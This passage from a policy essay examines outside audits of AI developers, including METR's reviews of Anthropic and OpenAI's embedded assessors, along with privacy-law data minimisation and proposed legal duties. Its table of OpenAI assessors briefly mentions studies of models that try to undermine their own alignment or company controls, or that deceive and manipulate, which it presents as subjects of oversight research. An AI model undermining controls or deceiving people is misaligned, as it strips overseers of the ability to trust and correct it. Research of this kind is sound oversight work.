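- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria, and can change the scope of the audit as problems emerge.
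- They check that tests measure what they are supposed to, and protect the criteria against gaming.
- Each conclusion states the assumptions behind it and lapses when they no longer hold, for example after a company changes its model.
- Companies can correct factual errors but cannot put undue pressure on the conclusions.
- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

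Auditors with these powers would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than the FTC's privacy assessors were. But they would still evaluate a company against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices, so a vague policy could limit them much as it could the auditors in Illinois.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and OpenAI later brought in all three evaluation organisations as assessors. The organisations stand to gain from more auditing, although several of the safeguards the paper proposes would also restrict them.

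### METR at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far that outsiders can judge an argument about risk and not only the paperwork around it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The section argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not support it.

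Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor who checked only procedures could have confirmed that Anthropic had conducted a survey and published a report, and would have had no reason to object.

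Anthropic gave METR much more access that autumn. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company did so because some safety information is too sensitive to publish, and it wants outsiders to study that information and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's, and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

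METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly, but the redactions leave readers to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in that report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

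METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statement with a fuller version. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the fuller version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, so someone checking only whether it was false might have accepted it.

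The difference mattered because a doubling was Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which appeared the next day, Ajeya Cotra concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra was a METR employee but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts.

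METR could publish its view, but only Anthropic could decide that the threshold had been met, which it did in its share filing of 10 November. METR may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic had warned investors earlier that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has given its outside assessors less freedom. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". That month the company also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including that OpenAI should get time to fix problems before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

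The first four agreements followed in November. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
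| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

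METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have been given substantive questions. Transluce, for example, will assess whether OpenAI's tests detect the behaviour they are meant to, rather than just confirm that staff ran them.

OpenAI has more control over what the public will learn. It can redact confidential information and ask for time before publication. It may ask Apollo Research to remove evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though some of the worst risks may arise from internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

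Apollo Research and Transluce can explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. These disclosures at least let readers tell whether an assessor found no problems or was not allowed to look.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the arrangements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet,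 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Contact with employees was already a sensitive subject. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

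The public evidence does not show which account is right. Either way, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Homewood and colleagues had listed staff self-censorship as a practical obstacle to outside reviews.

### Independence, competence and payment

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in banks, but Gyges points out that those examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

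Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its November reviews. In those reviews and the one in May, METR criticised Anthropic publicly and in detail. But METR has so far agreed that the risks it reviewed were low, so the reviews don't show how it would act if it thought a model too dangerous to release. The staffing problem is likely to grow now that METR has agreed to work inside OpenAI as well.

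Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but this may not make auditors more independent, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can still pick a lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms to prevent this, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay. If a levy on developers funded the audits and a public body chose the auditors, developers would lose that choice, but the public body would need officials who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

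Accounting firms know how to test records and controls but have less experience with AI models. Evaluators such as METR have that experience but are small. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. That could work for a compliance review, although the accountants and evaluators may disagree about what an ambiguous promise required.

### Judging risk without an agreed standard

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write. No comparable rule fixes how much a model may increase the risk of a biological attack. Two competent assessors could therefore study the same evidence and disagree about whether to release a model, and a developer could dismiss an unwelcome judgement as one group's opinion. Illinois will require its auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Cooley, but these govern how an audit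 is conducted, not how much risk is acceptable. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard called AEF-1, which also does not set an acceptable level of risk.

METR partly avoided the need for an agreed limit on risk by testing Anthropic's claims against Anthropic's own evidence and threshold. It found that a survey was too weak to support a conclusion, and that a figure of 1.97 was close to the threshold of 2. But this method works only if the developer makes claims precise enough to be shown wrong.

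Assessors could develop a shared standard by examining several companies and comparing their reasoning. METR is well placed to begin because it has worked with four of the largest developers. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. But other experts would need to see enough of the evidence to repeat a test, and in METR's most important assessment so far, most of the best evidence was redacted.

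## Can a narrowed duty be widened again?

In 2024 Maryland restored the general limit on data collection, which the FTC had left off its list of principles. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, in force since 1 October 2025, requires a strong form of data minimisation, the rule that a company should collect only the data it needs.

How much a duty to collect only necessary data restricts a company depends on what the data must be necessary for. Colorado's privacy law limits collection to what a company needs for the purposes it has specified, so a company can justify collecting more data by listing more purposes. Maryland's act instead lets a company collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the customer requested, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A company may collect, use or share sensitive data, such as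 health information and precise location, only when this is "strictly necessary" for the requested product, and may not sell it at all.

Suppose a weather app wants more data than it needs for a forecast. The two approaches would treat it roughly as follows:

| What the app wants to do | Limit tied to disclosed purposes | Maryland's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the user's town for the forecast | Allowed | Allowed |
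| Collect the user's contact list for advertising | Allowed if the policy lists advertising as a purpose | Not allowed, because the forecast does not need it |
| Collect the user's precise location | Allowed if a listed purpose needs it, often with consent | Allowed only if strictly necessary for the forecast |
| Sell the precise location | Often allowed with disclosure and consent | Not allowed, and the ban has no exception for consent |

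Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024), a law-firm analysis, traces this approach to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a proposed federal law that Congress did not pass. The bill's limit on collection still became part of a state law.

Maryland did not restore every limit. A company that has properly collected ordinary data can use it for any purpose compatible with those it disclosed, and for other purposes with consent. A shop that needs an address to deliver a parcel could still gain some freedom to use that address in other ways by writing a broader notice.

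The limit on collection also requires judgement. *Data Privacy in Maryland*, the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's guide for consumers and businesses, says companies can work out what is reasonably necessary from what a reasonable consumer would expect. This is close to the HEW committee's 1973 test, which depended on how the individual would reasonably understand an organisation's purposes. The privacy group EPIC made a similar argument when it supported the Maryland bill. But people's expectations can change with companies' behaviour. If every weather app tracks its users, a company may argue that users expect to be tracked.

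Opponents can also try to change the wording. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1365* (2025) would have replaced the test based on the requested product with a requirement that data be "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary". The original test was still in the statute in May 2026.

### One lawyer and no technologists

Maryland gave its Attorney General a broad new duty to enforce but no money for it. The office had asked for four more staff, which it considered the minimum for meaningful enforcement. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025), it had no technologists and only one lawyer with the necessary expertise, who could spend only part of their time on the act. Connecticut's privacy unit had six lawyers and a technical expert. Maryland's office expected to carry out few or no proactive investigations,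 and the act does not let individuals sue.

According to the report, this shortage matters more for misuse of data than for breaches. Companies have to notify the office of a breach, and in 2023 it received more than 1,500 such notices. But it gets no such notice when a company collects too much data. Consumers rarely see the violation, so they rarely complain, and investigators have to look for it in the company's data.

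Outside groups have tried to do some of that work. In August 2026 the immigrant-rights organisation We Are CASA and 11 other groups asked the Attorney General to investigate several data brokers, alleging that they illegally sold Marylanders' locations or sold personal information to immigration authorities. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, reports that two of the companies, Penlink and Thomson Reuters, denied breaking the law and that the Attorney General's office declined to comment. Maryland had strengthened the act's rules for data brokers a month earlier. No public enforcement action under the act appears to have followed, so it is too early to tell whether the new limit has changed what companies collect.

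### General Motors and bans on using data

The FTC has also banned some uses of data outright, without a new law. In 2023, for example, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. General Motors had sold data about where and how people drove. In January 2025 the FTC proposed to ban the company for five years from disclosing such data to consumer reporting agencies, which can supply it to insurers, and it made the order final a year later.

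This is a substantive rule, because GM cannot avoid it by rewriting its privacy policy. But it covers only one company and one kind of recipient, and it expires after five years. GM may then share the data with the agencies again if drivers consent. The rest of the order relies on consent too. In its replies to public comments, the FTC said the order protects drivers from excessive collection by limiting GM to data they have agreed to give.

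California used its own 2023 data minimisation rule to reach a settlement with GM over the same sales. In *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), the California Attorney General's office calls the settlement its justice department's first action to enforce that rule. GM had collected the data through OnStar, a service that can give directions or call an ambulance after a crash. It kept the data long after OnStar needed it and sold it to two data brokers. The settlement, which needed a court's approval, requires GM to pay $12.75 million, delete most of the driving data and stop selling such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

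The case did not test data minimisation alone, because GM had also stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data, and an ordinary deception case could have addressed that statement. GM's internal compliance programme required it to tell customers how it would use their information, but did not prevent the sales.

An older, narrower rule that forbids California insurers to use driving data to set rates protected Californians better. The investigation found that GM's data sales had not raised their premiums, probably because of this rule. Drivers elsewhere had no such protection, and some paid more. The ban worked even though GM had misled its customers, because it applied to the insurers who would have used the data. However, it did not stop brokers from learning where people drove.

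In October 2026 a coalition of 36 attorneys general, including Maryland's, announced a much larger settlement of $220 million, eleven times what GM had reportedly made from the sales. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*, GM must get drivers' express consent before it collects or discloses their driving and location data, run a privacy programme and undergo regular assessments. The penalty was severe, but these remedies are largely the ones the FTC had used for years.

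Enforcers may also narrow data minimisation by choosing the easiest cases. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes a settlement with an Iowa company that allegedly demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. An inspector can find that violation by reading the opt-out form, but would have to do far more work to find out whether the company holds too much data about everyone else.

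### Proposals to loosen the rules

Congress could undo Maryland's law by passing the SECURE Data Act, which would replace state privacy laws with a single national one. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026) argues that the bill would give companies more discretion over how they use and keep data. Brown and the officials who joined him have an interest in opposing the bill, since they would lose powers under it. But even if they are wrong about its effect on companies, a single national law would end state experiments like Maryland's.

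The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR and the cookie rules. At present a company must report a data breach to its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The proposal would require a report only when the risk is likely to be high, and would allow 96 hours. This would weaken the duty and make it harder to check, because the company has to judge how high the risk is. In Kesari's study, notice to a regulator seemed to be among the more useful provisions.

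The proposals on consent would weaken the rules in one respect and strengthen them in others. Websites could count their own visitors without asking, but they would have to let people refuse other cookies with one click and could not ask again for six months. They would also eventually have to respect a choice that people set once in their browser, the change that Farronato and colleagues estimated would help users most. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the Commission's proposals before they become law.

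### The case against half measures

Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, argue that AI policy is repeating privacy's mistakes. By a half measure they mean a policy too weak for the risk, typically because it is procedural, narrow or hard to enforce. They discuss four:

- **Transparency** lets people see a problem but does not give them the power to correct it.
- **Technical improvement**, such as reducing bias, can make a harmful system work better. A facial recognition system that identifies everyone equally well is also a better tool for surveillance.
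- **Ethical principles** that companies set for themselves cost little to adopt and are easy to ignore.
- **Individual control** leaves people to choose from options that the company designed.

They would keep the other three as parts of a larger system, but consider voluntary ethics codes ineffective. They mainly object that such measures let lawmakers avoid deciding what companies may do. Privacy law took this approach for 25 years, and they call the result "a spectacular failure". Half measures can also do harm by convincing the public that someone has dealt with the problem.

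Their main alternative is a duty of loyalty, modelled on the duties that doctors and lawyers owe the people who depend on them. A company could not use people's data or design its products in ways that substantially conflict with those people's best interests, even with their consent. Hartzog and colleagues add a duty of care, which would require reasonable precautions against harm even when the company gains nothing from the harm.

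They would support these duties with more specific rules, including testing before release, liability for foreseeable harm, and limits on manipulative design. They would ban some uses, such as emotion recognition, predictive policing, and hiring or firing by software alone. People could sue companies directly, and regulators would get more staff and money.

Their essay is mostly about surveillance, manipulation and automated decisions, and they regard the debate over human extinction as a distraction. A duty of loyalty would not fit every AI risk, because it protects people who use a company's product, and the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. The duty of care fits that case better, and California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a version of it.

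### Would broad duties turn into paperwork again?

Companies may reasonably object that they cannot tell in advance what loyalty requires. A chatbot that encourages a lonely person to keep talking may be comforting them, exploiting them for profit, or both. Hartzog and colleagues propose that lawmakers first pass a general ban on disloyal conduct, and that lawmakers and courts then add specific rules for the situations where companies have the most to gain from disloyalty. For example, the rules could be strict about using health data for marketing and looser about using it for medical research.

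The LabMD decision struck down a vague order without ruling on the underlying duty. A general duty could cover new forms of abuse while specific rules set out what companies must do about familiar ones. But privacy law also began with general principles and added details later. Unless the general duty remains enforceable, companies may come to treat the specific rules as their entire duty.

Enforcing broad duties is also expensive, as Maryland's experience suggests. Private lawsuits would not depend on a state's budget, and a duty of loyalty could make them easier to win, because a court could treat the betrayal itself as harm even if the customer had lost no money. This might have helped the airline passengers whose privacy claims failed because they could not show damages. But the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to produce records for their defence. Kesari estimated a smaller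 effect for the right to sue than for most other provisions of breach notification laws.

American employment law is the strongest reason to doubt that a narrowed duty can be widened again. It combined a substantive ban with private lawsuits, much as Hartzog and colleagues recommend, but many judges still accepted symbolic compliance.

A bill that Hartzog and colleagues praise shows how this could happen with AI. Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions. If a company had met the bill's other requirements, a court would have presumed that it had taken such care. For companies using these systems, those requirements included a risk management programme, impact assessments and notices to consumers. An enforcer could still have tried to show that the company had been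 careless, but the presumption would have made this harder.

The bill had also become narrower. A committee draft from February covered several kinds of harm from generative AI, including physical, financial and emotional injury. The duty in the version the Senate passed in April covered only discrimination. The bill then failed under the threat of a veto.

Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting a company use its procedures as evidence only if it can show that they worked. Under such a rule, GM could not have defended its sales by pointing to its compliance programme. Bans avoid some of this trouble because a court does not have to decide how much care was enough. But a ban can also become a formality. For example, a company forbidden to let software fire people could have a manager approve every decision without reading it.

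### Listing every change to a safety framework

Zhu makes a much more modest proposal for AI safety frameworks. Changes to these frameworks are often hard to identify from the companies' own accounts, so a developer would have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft, for example, would have had to state that its framework reviews had become less frequent.

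Existing rules do not quite require this. A company can satisfy California's duty to justify changes, or the European code's duty to summarise how and why the framework changed, with a general explanation that leaves out individual changes. Zhu found no improvement after California's law took effect in January 2026. Among revisions with a published account, the share of material changes that readers could not fully identify was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. These revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

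A complete list would be easy to produce, since the developer knows what it edited. It would particularly help auditors, because an auditor who sees only the current framework may treat a weakened promise as the normal standard and would have no reason to ask what it replaced. The EU's AI Office already receives updated frameworks from the companies that signed the code, so it could check their lists.

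Zhu's suggestion that a copy with every edit marked would automatically satisfy the duty seems too generous. For one of Anthropic's revisions, such a copy showed all five material changes, including two that readers could not fully identify from the company's written summaries, but it left the direction of two of the five unclear. As Zhu recognises, a developer could also bury an important change among hundreds of punctuation corrections. The developer should therefore have to provide both the marked copy and a separate list of the changes it considers material, and a regulator should be able to challenge that judgement.

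Even a perfect list under Zhu's rule would not stop a company from weakening its framework. The FTC's cases against retroactive changes to privacy policies went further. The rule would also miss a company that keeps its wording but tests its models less carefully, and it would do little about a commitment that was vague from the start. By Hartzog and colleagues' definition, the rule is a half measure, but one of the kind they would keep, because people cannot object to a weakening they do not know about.
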